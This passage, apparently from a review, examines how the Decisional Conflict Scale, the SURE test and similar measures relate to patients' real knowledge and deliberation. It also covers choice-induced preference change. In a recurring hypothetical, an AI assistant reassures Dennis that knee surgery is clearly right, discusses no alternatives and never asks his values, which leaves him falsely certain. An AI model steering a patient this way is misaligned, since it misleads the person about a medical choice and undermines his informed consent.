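The cut-offs describe whether people act, but researchers have used them to diagnose decisional conflict, and not always in the same way. In *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, 45 patients had an average score of 27.26, below the 37.5 that the researchers treat as the threshold for clinically significant conflict. *Power asymmetry and embarrassment in shared decision-making* calls scores of 25 or more "significant", which would include that average. *Current status and influencing factors of decision conflict among surrogate decision-makers* uses three categories and would class 27.26 as "moderate".

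Scores in this disputed range are very common. *Decisional Conflict Scale Findings among Patients and Surrogates Making Health Decisions* (2019), the second part of the anniversary review, reports an average of 29.7 before any decision support for people deciding for themselves, so a fairly small improvement can take a typical patient below the lower cut-off. Most of the studies in the first part of the review did not report when in the decision process they measured conflict, which makes their scores even harder to interpret.

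### Does a high score predict trouble?

According to the manual, with each one-unit rise in the score, people are 59 times more likely to change their minds, 23 times more likely to delay the decision, 5 times more likely to regret it and 3 times more likely to fail a knowledge test. All four figures come from an unpublished master's thesis, *Predicting downstream effects of high decisional conflict* (Sun, 2005), which combined individual data from 10 clinical trials.

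The manual does not define a unit. It can't be one point out of 100, because a 10-point difference would then multiply the odds of changing one's mind by more than 100 quadrillion. It only makes sense as one point on the 1-to-5 scale, which equals 25 points on the present 100-point scale. This is the difference between answering "agree" to every item and choosing the neutral answer to every item.

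The figures are also odds ratios, so they don't show how many times more likely people were to do something. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. Suppose that 10 in 100 people with a score of 25 delay their decision, which gives odds of 10 to 90. Multiplying those odds by Sun's ratio for delay, 23.81, means that about 73 in 100 people with a score of 50 would delay. Delay would then be about 7 times as likely, which is a big increase but far less than 23.81 times.

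The estimates are also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for delay runs from 4.66 to 121.51, so in the same example anywhere from 34 to 93 people in 100 might delay. The 59-fold figure has an interval from 4.09 to 861.05 and applies only to people who changed from the status quo. The manual leaves out the ratio for those who gave up an active treatment, which was 3.39. The estimate for regret is more precise, at 5.52 (3.35 to 9.12). A score 10 points higher would go with roughly double the odds of regret.

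The knowledge result comes from the informed subscale, not the total score. Sun warns that a low score on that subscale does not guarantee that a patient is well informed, and advises clinicians to check with follow-up questions.

O'Connor also cites a study in which Australian men responded to scenarios about prostate cancer screening. With each additional unit of decisional conflict, they were 19% more likely to blame their doctor for a hypothetical bad outcome, regardless of their age or knowledge.

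Even with these corrections, people who score high are probably more likely to delay and to regret their decisions. Some of this follows from the items themselves, since a patient who disagrees with "I expect to stick with my decision" is already saying that he may change his mind. But the link between low scores and less regret in those trials doesn't mean that lowering the score by any method will prevent regret. If Dennis finds out about kneeling only when he goes back to work, he may regret the operation despite his score of 25.

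## How well do the SURE test and other short measures of certainty work?

Filling in and scoring the DCS's 16 statements takes too long for most appointments, so O'Connor and France Légaré of Université Laval in Quebec designed the SURE test, which has one yes/no question for each of four subscales. Its name comes from the initials of the four topics. They left out the effective decision subscale because it does not suit patients who are still deciding.

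| Letter | Question | Stands for |
|---|---|---|
| S | Do you feel sure about the best choice for you? | Sure of myself |
| U | Do you know the benefits and risks of each option? | Understand information |
| R | Are you clear about which benefits and risks matter most to you? | Risk-benefit ratio |
| E | Do you have enough support and advice to make a choice? | Encouragement |

Each "yes" scores 1 and each "no" scores 0, so a higher total means less decisional conflict, the reverse of the DCS. A total of 3 or less out of 4 signals decisional conflict, so a single "no" is enough. Légaré and O'Connor took the format from CAGE, four yes/no questions that doctors use to detect alcohol problems.

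Some of the questions cover two things. A patient who knows the benefits of an operation but not its risks cannot accurately answer the second question. None of the four questions is about pressure.

Dennis would answer "yes" to every question and score 4. Joan is still torn between her income and her sleep, so she would have to answer "no" to the first question. She would score 3, and the test would flag her. Flagging Joan does little harm, since her doctor would ask what was troubling her. Dennis's result is more worrying, because a full score gives the doctor no reason to ask him anything.

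### The first validation

Légaré, Kearing and colleagues first tested the questions in *Are you SURE?* (2010), and O'Connor reprints their results in the DCS manual. In Quebec, 123 French-speaking pregnant women who were considering prenatal screening for Down's syndrome completed both SURE and the DCS. At a hospital in New Hampshire, 1,474 English-speaking patients answered only SURE, after watching a video decision aid about their condition. The response rate among the New Hampshire patients was only 34%, and those who responded may have been unusually engaged with their decision.

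Among the women, SURE and DCS scores had a correlation of −0.46, which is negative because the scales run in opposite directions. The two questionnaires shared only about a fifth of their variation (0.46² ≈ 0.21), although they are supposed to measure the same thing. SURE also flagged conflict more often, in 18 of the 123 women, while only 7 of the 141 who completed the DCS scored above 37.5.

Cronbach's alpha was 0.54 for the women and 0.65 for the patients, both below the usual threshold of 0.70. This is partly because the test is short. With 16 questions and the same average correlation between questions, the patients' alpha would be 0.88. Removing the support question, to which 98% of the women answered "yes", raised their alpha to 0.61.

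The manual also gives an alpha of 0.86 for the same 1,474 patients, a few lines above the detailed results, which give 0.65. The higher figure is almost certainly a copying error. It also appears in the manual's entry for the 10-item DCS, which O'Connor tested with 63 women considering breast cancer options. In both entries, the same sentence follows it, about scores changing after a video and after counselling. The New Hampshire patients answered SURE only once, so their answers could not have shown any change.

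Alpha has varied widely since then. It was 0.75 among candidates for an implanted heart defibrillator in *Evaluating the feasibility of conducting a trial using a patient decision aid*, and 0.94 among the patients in *Decisional conflict and its determinants among patients with cancer undergoing immunotherapy*. Four questions can reach 0.94 only if their average correlation is about 0.80, so most of those patients must have given the same answer to all four. A doctor could not have used their answers to tell where the problem lay, even though the alpha looks excellent.

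### Who gets a full score?

Of the New Hampshire patients, 981 (67%) scored 4. SURE can't rank these people against one another, so it is a poor tool for comparing two good decision aids.

The test did separate patients who had chosen a treatment from those who had not. Only 4% of those with a full score were still undecided, compared with 34% of those who scored 3. Below 3, the score made little difference, with 41% undecided at a score of 2, 46% at 1 and 35% at 0, though only 20 patients scored 0. More than 60% of the patients SURE flagged had already chosen a treatment, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that someone can't decide.

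The answers to the separate questions are more revealing. Of the 292 patients with knee osteoarthritis, 98% said they knew the benefits and risks of each option and 95% said they were clear about what mattered most, but only 75% felt sure. So at least 23% felt informed but unsure, as Joan does. The gap was wider for prostate cancer, where 96% felt they knew the benefits and risks but 59% felt sure. A score of 3 can't distinguish these patients, who may need only time, from someone who feels sure but reports not knowing the risks and so needs information.

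### Two accuracy studies with very different results

Researchers describe the accuracy of a screening test with two percentages. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

Ferron Parayre, Labrecque and colleagues (2014), in *Validation of SURE, a Four-Item Clinical Checklist for Detecting Decisional Conflict*, estimated both for patients with acute respiratory infections who had just discussed antibiotics with a family doctor. Of the 712 patients in the study, 654 completed both SURE and the DCS. The researchers counted a DCS score above 37.5 as clinically significant conflict. Sensitivity was 94% and specificity 90%, which corresponds to these numbers of patients:

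| | DCS above 37.5 | DCS 37.5 or below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE 3 or less (flagged) | 32 | 63 | 95 |
| SURE 4 (cleared) | 2 | 557 | 559 |
| Total | 34 | 620 | 654 |

Only 32 of the 95 flagged patients (34%) had significant conflict according to the DCS. The test's sensitivity and specificity were both high, but patients without conflict outnumbered those with it by 18 to 1, so wrongly flagging about 10% of the patients without conflict produced more false alarms than there were real cases.

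Conflict is much more common in some other decisions. In a study cited by Ferron Parayre and colleagues, 52% of men who were undecided about having a vasectomy had significant conflict. If SURE were equally accurate for them, it would correctly flag 49 of every 100 and wrongly flag 5, so 91% of those flagged would have significant conflict.

The 2014 study also reports an overall accuracy of 90.1%, meaning that SURE and the DCS classified about nine in ten patients the same way. That figure is unimpressive, because classifying every patient as free of conflict would have matched the DCS 94.8% of the time while identifying nobody who needed help. Ferron Parayre and colleagues call for testing SURE in groups where conflict is more common.

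*SURE Test Accuracy for Decisional Conflict Screening among Parents* (Boland, Légaré and colleagues, 2019) examined 185 parents making a health decision for a child in primary care. Their average DCS score was only 4.2 out of 100. Specificity was 96%, but sensitivity was 32%, so SURE missed about two thirds of the parents who had decisional conflict according to the DCS. Internal consistency was low (alpha = 0.38). The researchers still judged the test's properties acceptable, but warned that a full score does not rule out conflict.

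The 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity are far apart, at 79% to 99% in the first study and 20% to 44% in the second. But both estimates depend on few people. The 185 parents had an average DCS score of 4.2, so at most 20 of them can have scored above 37.5, and at most 31 can have scored 25 or higher.

The different answer options could explain some of the missed cases. A parent with mild doubts can choose "neither agree nor disagree" throughout the DCS and score 50, but SURE offers only "yes" and "no", and she may well find "yes" closer. Careless answers could also explain some. Someone who mistakes "strongly disagree" for the favourable end of the DCS scores 100 and may still answer "yes" to all of SURE. Because so few parents have high scores, a few such mistakes would lower the sensitivity considerably. Until someone finds out which explanation is right, a clinician has more reason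 to act on a "no" than to rely on four "yes" answers.

### Agreement between two questionnaires

Ferron Parayre and colleagues test SURE against the DCS, which they call the "gold standard". The DCS is a longer version of much the same questions, answered by the same patient. The standard for a rapid throat test, by comparison, might be a laboratory culture, whose result doesn't depend on what the patient believes. SURE's sensitivity of 94% therefore means that nearly all the patients who reported a lot of conflict on the DCS also reported some on SURE. If Dennis had been in the study, he would have counted as correctly cleared, because he would have reported feeling informed and sure on both questionnaires.

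In the antibiotics study, patients answered SURE and then the DCS in the same booklet. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the two results agree more closely. But decisional conflict can change from one day to the next, so the researchers could not have given the two tests a week apart.

The researchers also telephoned patients two weeks later to look for evidence outside the two questionnaires. Patients whom SURE had flagged regretted their decision more, but they were no less likely to have stuck to it and no more likely to have seen a doctor again about the same illness. The only link found was therefore with another feeling. The study could easily have missed a real difference in behaviour, because SURE had flagged fewer than 100 people and a short course of antibiotics may leave little to reconsider.

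Researchers have since used SURE to check other questionnaires. *Development and psychometric evaluation of a decision quality instrument*, a study about lung cancer screening, uses answers to SURE as one of its measures of whether a new instrument is valid. Agreement with SURE only weakly supports a new measure of decision quality, because SURE was validated against the DCS, which O'Connor found was only weakly correlated with tested knowledge.

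### Other short questionnaires

The Satisfaction With Decision scale has six statements for people who have already chosen. They cover whether the person feels adequately informed, whether the choice fits their values, whether they expect to carry it out and whether they are satisfied with it. The scale is similar to the DCS's effective decision subscale and has the same weakness. Dennis is satisfied with his choice, so he would score well even if he made it too early.

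*Preparation for Decision Making Scale* (Graham and O'Connor, 1996) instead has patients rate what a decision aid did for them, using 10 questions scored from 1 to 5. One question is whether the aid helped them think about the pros and cons of each option, and another is whether it helped them know that "the decision depends on what matters most to you". If Dennis took these questions literally, he would give his assistant low marks for both, since it discussed only surgery and never asked what mattered to him. But he is grateful to it, and people who like a tool may give it high marks for everything. The scale is also of little use for comparing an aid with ordinary care, because patients who received no aid have nothing to rate.

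Trials do not always include the most useful questions. *Decision aid for patients considering total knee arthroplasty with preference report*, a pilot trial for people considering a knee replacement, used SURE and four of the 10 preparation questions. It kept the question about what matters most but left out the one about pros and cons.

The Decision Self-Efficacy Scale measures confidence in one's ability to make decisions, according to OHRI's *Decision Self-Efficacy*. Patients rate from 0 to 4 how confident they are that they could do things such as understand the information, ask questions without feeling stupid and handle unwanted pressure. One item in O'Connor's *Decision Self-Efficacy Scale* (1995) is about delaying the decision if they need more time. Joan could score high because the ability to wait counts as a strength on this scale, whereas her delay would be a warning sign in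 the Ottawa framework. Dennis might also score high, because he may well be able to ask good questions even though he didn't ask any that evening.

Some researchers use a single question. *Impact of a Digital Decision Aid*, a trial with Chinese speakers in Hong Kong who were choosing between two forms of therapy for depression, included a question about the stage of decision making alongside SURE and the DCS. Its six answers range from not having started to think about the choices to having "already made a decision and am unlikely to change my mind". The question measures how closed a decision is, so it can help researchers spot a sudden jump. In one evening Dennis went from dreading the choice to being ready to give the last answer. Ruth might well have given the same answer by the end of her evening, so a researcher would still need to know what happened in between.

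A plain rating of certainty, for example from 0 to 10, is even quicker, and an AI assistant could ask for one several times during a conversation. But a person who answers 8 could mean more than one thing.

### Knowing what one thinks and thinking it right

Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007) found in *Unpacking Attitude Certainty* that certainty has two parts, clarity (the sense of knowing what one's attitude is) and correctness (the sense that the attitude is right). In their first experiment, people's answers to questions about certainty fell into two groups matching these parts. In two further experiments, having people express an attitude repeatedly affected clarity, and telling them how many others agreed affected correctness.

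Joan is clear about her values and knows exactly how much her income and her sleep matter to her, but she can't think of either choice as the correct one. Dennis may feel that his choice is correct without being clear about his values. The assistant told him that most patients are satisfied and that surgery was clearly the right next step, and this kind of outside confirmation raises a person's sense of correctness. SURE's first question doesn't distinguish clarity from correctness, since a person can feel "sure about the best choice" in either sense. Its third question is closer to clarity.

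Both parts are feelings, and clarity can rise without any new thought about the matter. In the first experiment in *Values and attitude certainty* (2022), 190 American students read an editorial against civil rights policies and wrote down their thoughts about it. A computer then gave some of them a fake score for how far those thoughts came from their important values. The score was 2 out of 10 for one group and 9 for another, whatever they had written, and a third group received no score. Students who got the 9 rated the clarity of their attitude at 6.36 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.57 for those who got the 2 and 5.59 for those without a score. The groups' attitudes to the policies did not differ. Ratings of correctness were also somewhat higher after a 9, but the differences were not statistically significant.

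In two further experiments, students who believed their attitude was strongly based on their values also believed they had put more effort into thinking about the message. If the same happens with medical decisions, an assistant could make Dennis feel he had deliberated by telling him that surgery reflected what mattered to him, without ever having asked him what did. Listening may have a similar effect on clarity. *Values and attitude certainty* cites research by Itzchakov and colleagues (2018) in which people became clearer about an opinion when someone listened to them, but no more convinced that it was correct.

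These experiments were about attitudes, not treatment choices, and the effect of the false score was less than one point out of nine. But Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker's last experiment suggests that people become more resistant to arguments against their view as their feelings of clarity and correctness increase. If Dennis's surgeon mentions kneeling at the next appointment, Dennis may be harder to persuade to reconsider than he was before he talked to the assistant.

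## Do people who feel informed and certain know more, or deliberate more?

Ruth and Dennis both said they knew the risks of a knee replacement, though Dennis had read only that serious complications are rare. O'Connor found a weak correlation between DCS scores and tested knowledge, which suggests that patients like Dennis are not unusual. Other researchers have since asked patients how informed they feel and then checked what they know.

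For the DECISIONS survey, interviewers telephoned a national sample of Americans aged 40 and over between November 2006 and May 2007. In the previous two years, each of the 2,575 participants had made one of nine common decisions about medication, cancer screening or elective surgery. *How does feeling informed relate to being informed?* (2010) reports that participants rated how informed they felt from 0 to 10 and answered factual questions about their decision. Of the participants, 36% chose 10 ("extremely well-informed"), 30% chose 8 or 9, and 33% chose 7 or less.

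People who knew more were no more likely to choose 10. The odds ratio was 0.94, where 1 would mean no relationship, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 1.42. The results differed between the three kinds of decision:

| Kind of decision | Odds ratio linking knowledge to feeling extremely well informed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | 0.58 | 0.33 to 1.02 |
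| Medication | 0.99 | 0.54 to 1.83 |
| Surgery | 3.07 | 0.90 to 10.54 |

For screening, people who knew more tended to feel less well informed, while for surgery they tended to feel better informed. Neither result quite reached statistical significance, but the overall figure of 0.94 may well combine two opposite tendencies. The estimate for surgery matters most for Ruth and Dennis but is the least precise. Patients who had an operation may have had more chances to find out what they didn't know, for instance when a surgeon asked for their consent.

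People who trusted their doctor more were more likely to feel extremely well informed about all three kinds of decision. People with less education or lower incomes were more likely to feel this way about medication and screening. People with less education may find it harder to tell what information is missing, or may be more inclined to choose the top of a scale.

Survey participants were recalling decisions made up to two years earlier, so some may have forgotten facts they knew when they decided. The main analysis compared people who chose 10 with everyone else, so it could have missed a difference in knowledge between those who chose 3 and those who chose 9.

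*Knowledge and values for cancer screening decisions* (Hoffman, Elmore and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar mismatch in an internet survey of 1,452 Americans aged 40 and over. Most felt well informed about cancer screening, yet they typically answered only about half the knowledge questions correctly. Most also greatly overestimated the lifetime risk of getting cancer or dying from it.

### Recent comparisons

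The link is clearer when people rate their understanding of something they have just read. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) gave 275 Romanian adults a consent text for an imaginary diagnostic procedure, followed by eight multiple-choice questions. Self-rated understanding of the text correlated with the number of correct answers at 0.35, so each accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the other. People's ratings of how well they understand medical terms in general had almost no correlation with their test scores (0.06).

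On average, participants answered 6.8 of the eight questions correctly. Such an easy test leaves little room for scores to differ, which may have weakened the correlation. The researchers recruited through Facebook, WhatsApp and personal emails, and about seven in ten participants had a degree. Those who said they would sign the consent form scored no better than those who would refuse or were undecided.

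Fricke, Garau and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived versus actual understanding of combination therapies and biomarker-driven treatment*, asked European cancer patients, survivors and a few carers whether they had received enough information about treatment options, and whether an oncologist had ever discussed combining treatments. Of the 985 people who answered both questions, 452 said that no oncologist had discussed it, and 254 of them (56%) still felt adequately informed. Another 121 could not remember, and 92 of them (76%) felt adequately informed.

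The two answers were only modestly related (Cramér's V was 0.27, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Fricke and colleagues conclude that judging patients by whether they feel informed misclassifies about one in four. That conclusion is probably too strong, because they had no medical records to check the answers against. A combination may also have been unsuitable for some of these patients, who could have been well informed without hearing about it.

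Their comparison of benefits and harms is more useful. In the sample, 195 people could name a benefit of combined treatment but no harm, and only 55 could name a harm but no benefit. Dennis's knowledge is lopsided in the same way. The sample was self-selected and 86% female, so the exact ratio may not apply to other patients.

### Feeling sure without weighing the choice

These studies are about knowledge, but a patient can know the facts without weighing them. Lust, Bronsgeest and colleagues (2023) measured both knowledge and deliberation in *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*. In the Netherlands, all pregnant women can have a free scan at 18 to 21 weeks that looks for structural problems in the fetus. The researchers surveyed 894 women who had chosen the scan, after their counselling and before the scan itself.

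Women had to meet three conditions to count as having made an informed choice. They had to answer at least four of six true-or-false questions correctly. They had to have a positive attitude to the scan, since they had chosen to have it. They also had to score at least 18 out of 30 on six statements about deliberation, such as whether they had weighed the pros and cons. A woman who chose the middle answer to all six statements would score exactly 18, just enough to pass.

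After excluding women with a neutral attitude, the researchers classified 455 choices as informed and 376 (45.2%) as uninformed. Of the uninformed choices, 290 lacked only deliberation, 38 lacked only sufficient knowledge, and 46 lacked both. Without deliberation in the definition, about 90% of the choices would have counted as informed.

The women also completed the DCS. These are the median scores:

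| | Informed choice | Uninformed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| Informed | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| Values clarity | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| Support | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Uncertainty | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Effective decision | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The total score contains some information about how the women had decided. The difference of 6.3 points was highly statistically significant, but a woman's score would change by about that much if she changed four of her 16 answers from "strongly agree" to "agree". Both medians are well below the lower cut-off of 25. The scores in each group were also widely spread, with the middle half covering about 20 points. Roughly estimated, assuming normally distributed scores, a randomly chosen woman from the informed group would score lower than one from the uninformed group about six times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance.

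The items about certainty barely separated the groups. The median certainty subscore was 8.3 whether or not the choice was informed, which is the score for strongly agreeing with two of the three statements and agreeing with the third. The spread of answers differed slightly between the groups (p = 0.021), but a small difference is easy to detect with more than 800 women. Nearly all the difference in the total score came from the subscales on information, values and support.

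Deliberation was self-reported too, so a habit of agreeing with statements could have exaggerated its link with low conflict. But many women were sure of their choice and still said they had hardly weighed it, so they had not mistaken their certainty for deliberation.

It is debatable whether the women should have deliberated more. Lust and colleagues believe that the lack of deliberation did no harm, because most women knew enough, had little decisional conflict and did not feel pressured. Low conflict is weak support for this view, since a woman who never saw the scan as a choice would also report little conflict. The women's knowledge is stronger support, because a woman who knows what the scan can find and wants the reassurance may have little left to weigh. Some may also have thought about the scan in an earlier pregnancy, since 62% had given birth before.

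In an earlier Dutch study, 76.8% of women made an informed choice about screening for Down's syndrome and similar conditions. The blood test for that screening cost women 175 euros, and Lust and colleagues suggest that having to pay may make more of them stop and think.

### Two averages that improve together

There is good evidence that decision aids make people better informed and more likely to feel informed. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* combines randomised trials that compared aids with usual care. Aids raised knowledge scores by 11.9 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 10.6 to 13.2) in 107 trials. They lowered the DCS subscore for feeling uninformed by 10.0 points (7.7 to 12.3) in 58 trials, and the subscore for unclear values by 7.9 points (6.0 to 9.7) in 55. The reviewers rated the evidence for all three effects as high-certainty.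 People who used an aid were also almost twice as likely to judge the risks accurately.

The informed subscale asks patients whether they know the options, benefits and risks. The trials report group averages, which don't show whether the same people improved on both this subscale and a knowledge test. The averages therefore aren't enough to conclude that the subscale is a reasonable substitute for a test.

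Suppose that 100 patients receive a decision aid. Half read it carefully and gain 24 points on the knowledge test, but feel no better informed because they now see how complicated the choice is. The other half skim it, learn nothing and feel 20 points better informed. On average, knowledge rises by 12 points and feeling uninformed falls by 10, almost exactly as in the Cochrane review, but the patients who feel better informed are the ones who learned nothing. Real patients are unlikely to divide so neatly. Many probably do feel better informed because they have learned something, but the averages alone can't show how many.

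Some trials have found a change in how much patients know or in how informed they feel, but not in both. *Providing information about options in patient decision aids* (Feldman-Stewart, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) reviewed trials that compared simple aids with more detailed ones. In one trial, patients with the detailed aid knew more but did not score better on the informed subscale. In another, they felt better informed and had a more accurate idea of the risks that mattered most to the decision, although their overall knowledge was no higher.

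Decision aids can also affect knowledge much more than decisional conflict. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction*, combined 30 trials with cancer patients. The aids raised knowledge by 0.91 standard deviations but lowered decisional conflict by only 0.23. Brochures raised knowledge without a clear effect on conflict, whereas web-based aids raised knowledge and lowered conflict. The comparison between formats was exploratory, and not every trial measured both outcomes.

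In a German trial, the age group that knew more felt less informed. Kautz-Freimuth, Lautz and colleagues (2024), in *Decisional conflict and knowledge in women with BRCA1/2 pathogenic variants*, studied 417 women with inherited gene variants that greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The women were choosing between options such as closer monitoring and preventive surgery. Before receiving any aid, those aged 18 to 40 answered 10.5 of 15 knowledge questions correctly, compared with 9.8 among older women. But the younger women scored worse on the informed subscale (33.5 versus 27.4).

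They may have been right to feel that way. Many still had to consider whether to have children and whether they would want to breastfeed, so they may have needed information that the test did not cover. A person's sense of being informed depends on both how much she knows and how much she thinks she needs to know.

Three months later, younger women who had received the aid scored 22.1 on the informed subscale, compared with 30.0 for those who had not. Their knowledge scores, 11.5 and 11.0, did not differ statistically significantly. If the trial had used only the subscale, the aid would have appeared to clearly improve younger women's knowledge. Among the older women, the aid improved both measures. These exploratory analyses do not establish that younger women learned nothing from the aid.

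People may also become better judges of what they know. *An interactive, online decision aid assessing patient goals and preferences* describes a pilot study of patients with aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. The correlation between how much they thought they knew and how much they did know was −0.02 at the start and 0.51 after they had used an online aid and then seen a doctor. The second figure is based on only 22 patients, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

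But the two measures rose at different times. Average test scores rose from 3.31 out of 5 to 3.93 after the aid, then only to 4.05 after the consultation. Self-rated knowledge rose from 3.52 to 3.78 after the aid, then to 4.82 after the consultation. Patients therefore did most of their learning with the aid, but didn't feel much more knowledgeable until they had seen the doctor. The doctors may have cleared up doubts that the test didn't cover, or simply reassured the patients.

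### Why people miss the gaps in their knowledge

Psychologists have studied a similar problem with everyday objects. Most people feel they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
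2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them worked.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

The ratings fell after people tried to explain. A later estimate from two of the original studies put the effect at about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, or of procedures, such as how to cook pasta.

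One explanation, proposed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people mistake knowing what something does for knowing how it does it. Knowing that a knee replacement relieves pain and lets people walk again could be enough for Dennis to feel he understands the operation, even if he couldn't explain how an artificial joint would affect a day's work in a garden.

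People may also count other people's knowledge as their own. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which people overestimated their understanding of a topic more when they thought others in their community understood it well. This could help explain why patients in the DECISIONS survey who trusted their doctor felt so well informed, although nobody has tested this with these patients. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, easy access to search engines and AI may have a similar effect.

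The illusion is only a partial explanation, because many items in a medical knowledge test are facts, such as how many patients still have pain a year after surgery, and people are better at judging whether they know facts. The illusion probably matters more for deliberation, because imagining life after an operation means working out how one thing leads to another.

A drop in confidence after explaining something doesn't prove that a person has found a particular gap, either. In three experiments reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), people rated their understanding of six things, explained one, and then rated all six again. Their ratings also fell for the things they had not explained. After trying to explain a zip, for example, they felt they knew less about how snow forms. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied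 out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings fell too, and in the second experiment the drop was about half as large as it was for people who gave an explanation.

Meyers and colleagues consider whether failing to explain one thing makes people doubt their understanding of others, or whether the illusion is just part of a general overconfidence. In either case, a nurse who asked Dennis to explain the operation before he filled in the DCS might well get a higher and more realistic score. But he could become less sure without thinking about kneeling, so she would still have to ask him about his work.

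## Does making a choice lower the score by itself?

Asking Dennis to explain a knee replacement could make him less sure without teaching him anything about kneeling. Choosing could make him more sure, and so lower his DCS score, even if he gave the decision no further thought.

Making a choice would lower the score partly because the scale's last four statements, such as those on being satisfied with the decision and sticking with it, assume that the patient has made one. Suppose Joan, who is still torn, has to give the hospital an answer by Friday and picks surgery. If she moves from the middle box to "agree" on those four statements, her score falls by 6.25 points. If having chosen also moves her from "disagree" to "agree" on the three statements about certainty, it falls by another 9.4. Her score would drop by almost 16 points without her learning anything new. That is more than twice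 the difference in scores between informed and uninformed choices in the pregnancy-scan study by Lust and colleagues.

Whether people really do feel surer once they have chosen is a question that psychologists have studied since the 1950s.

### Liking what one has chosen

According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs don't fit with what they have done. A woman who chooses a toaster over a desk lamp gives up what she liked about the lamp. She can ease the discomfort by coming to like the toaster more and the lamp less, which psychologists call dissonance reduction. Lee and Holyoak (2024) describe this as the common explanation for why people's ratings of two options move further apart after they choose between them.

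Brehm, in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), recruited 225 students for what he said was market research. They rated eight products, including a toaster, a lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, most could choose between two of the products. Brehm put the chosen one in its box, tied it with string and placed it with the student's belongings. Later he asked her to rate all eight again.

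Before rating the products a second time, every student read invented reports on four of them. Among students whose reports did not cover the two products they had chosen between, the chosen product gained 0.26 points on average and the rejected one lost 0.66 when the two had started with similar ratings, so the gap between them widened by 0.92. When one had started well ahead, which made the choice easier, the gap widened by 0.62. The difference was clearer among students whose reports did cover the two products, with the gap widening by 0.79 after a hard choice and 0.11 after an easy one. Students who received a product as a gift, without choosing, liked it no more than before. All these figures allow for the tendency of high ratings to drift back towards the average.

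Knox and Inkster (1968) asked 141 bettors at a racetrack to rate their horse's chances of winning on a seven-point scale. Some were about to place a two-dollar bet and others had just placed one. The typical rating was 3.48 before the bet and 4.81 after it. The people still waiting had presumably picked a horse already, so the main difference was that the others had committed their money. Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, found the same pattern among visitors to a Canadian exhibition who were about to play a game of chance or had just agreed to play, even though nothing they could have learned in between would have improved their odds.

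### How fixed preferences can seem to move apart

Brehm's design has a flaw that went largely unnoticed for half a century. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), showed that ratings can move apart in this way even if nobody's preferences change. Their argument is easiest to follow with invented numbers:

1. A hundred people rank 15 art prints. Their tastes stay the same throughout, but a ranking is an imprecise record of taste, and a print that someone puts seventh today might come ninth tomorrow.
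2. Each person chooses between the prints they ranked seventh and ninth. Seventy-five choose the seventh and 25 choose the ninth.
3. The choice provides more evidence of what each person likes. Those who chose the seventh print probably do prefer it, whereas many of those who chose the ninth probably preferred that one all along.
4. Everyone ranks the prints again. On average, the print that was seventh is still two places ahead of the one that was ninth. But it is three places ahead among the 75 people who chose it, and one place behind among the other 25.
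5. The researcher works out how far the chosen print has moved relative to the rejected one. For the 75 people it has gained one place. For the other 25 it has gained three, from two places behind to one place ahead. The average gain is 1.5 places.

In general, if a share *p* of people choose the print they ranked higher, *d* is its original lead, and *g* is its later lead among the people who chose it, then

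apparent spread = 2*p*(*g* − *d*)

Here that is 2 × 0.75 × (3 − 2) = 1.5. This difference comes entirely from sorting people by what they chose, although a researcher would normally take it as evidence of dissonance reduction.

Brehm left out 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower, and he reported that this did not explain his results. But leaving such people out does not solve the problem, because those who remain chose the product they first rated higher, and they tend to rate it even further above the other the second time, even if choosing has no effect.

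Chen and Risen tested the argument with 80 students. Half chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before ranking all the prints again, as in the usual design, and the chosen print rose 2.20 places relative to the rejected one. The other half made that choice only after the second ranking. In their second ranking, the print they later chose had already risen 1.75 places relative to the other, which the choice could not have caused. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

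These students knew they would get only one of the many prints they chose, so they may have had little to feel uncomfortable about. In a second experiment, 100 students expected to receive the print they picked. The gain was 1.94 places for those who chose first and 0.94 for those who chose last, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.06). So about half of the apparent effect was present before the choice.

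Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be recovered. But the experiments don't depend on the proof. Izuma and Murayama, in *Choice-induced preference change in the free-choice paradigm* (2013), simulated people with fixed preferences and imprecise ratings. The simulated ratings also moved apart, and more so after hard choices than after easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts.

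The objection does not apply to the racetrack study, because Knox and Inkster compared people before and after a bet and did not sort them by which horse they had picked.

### What is left after the correction

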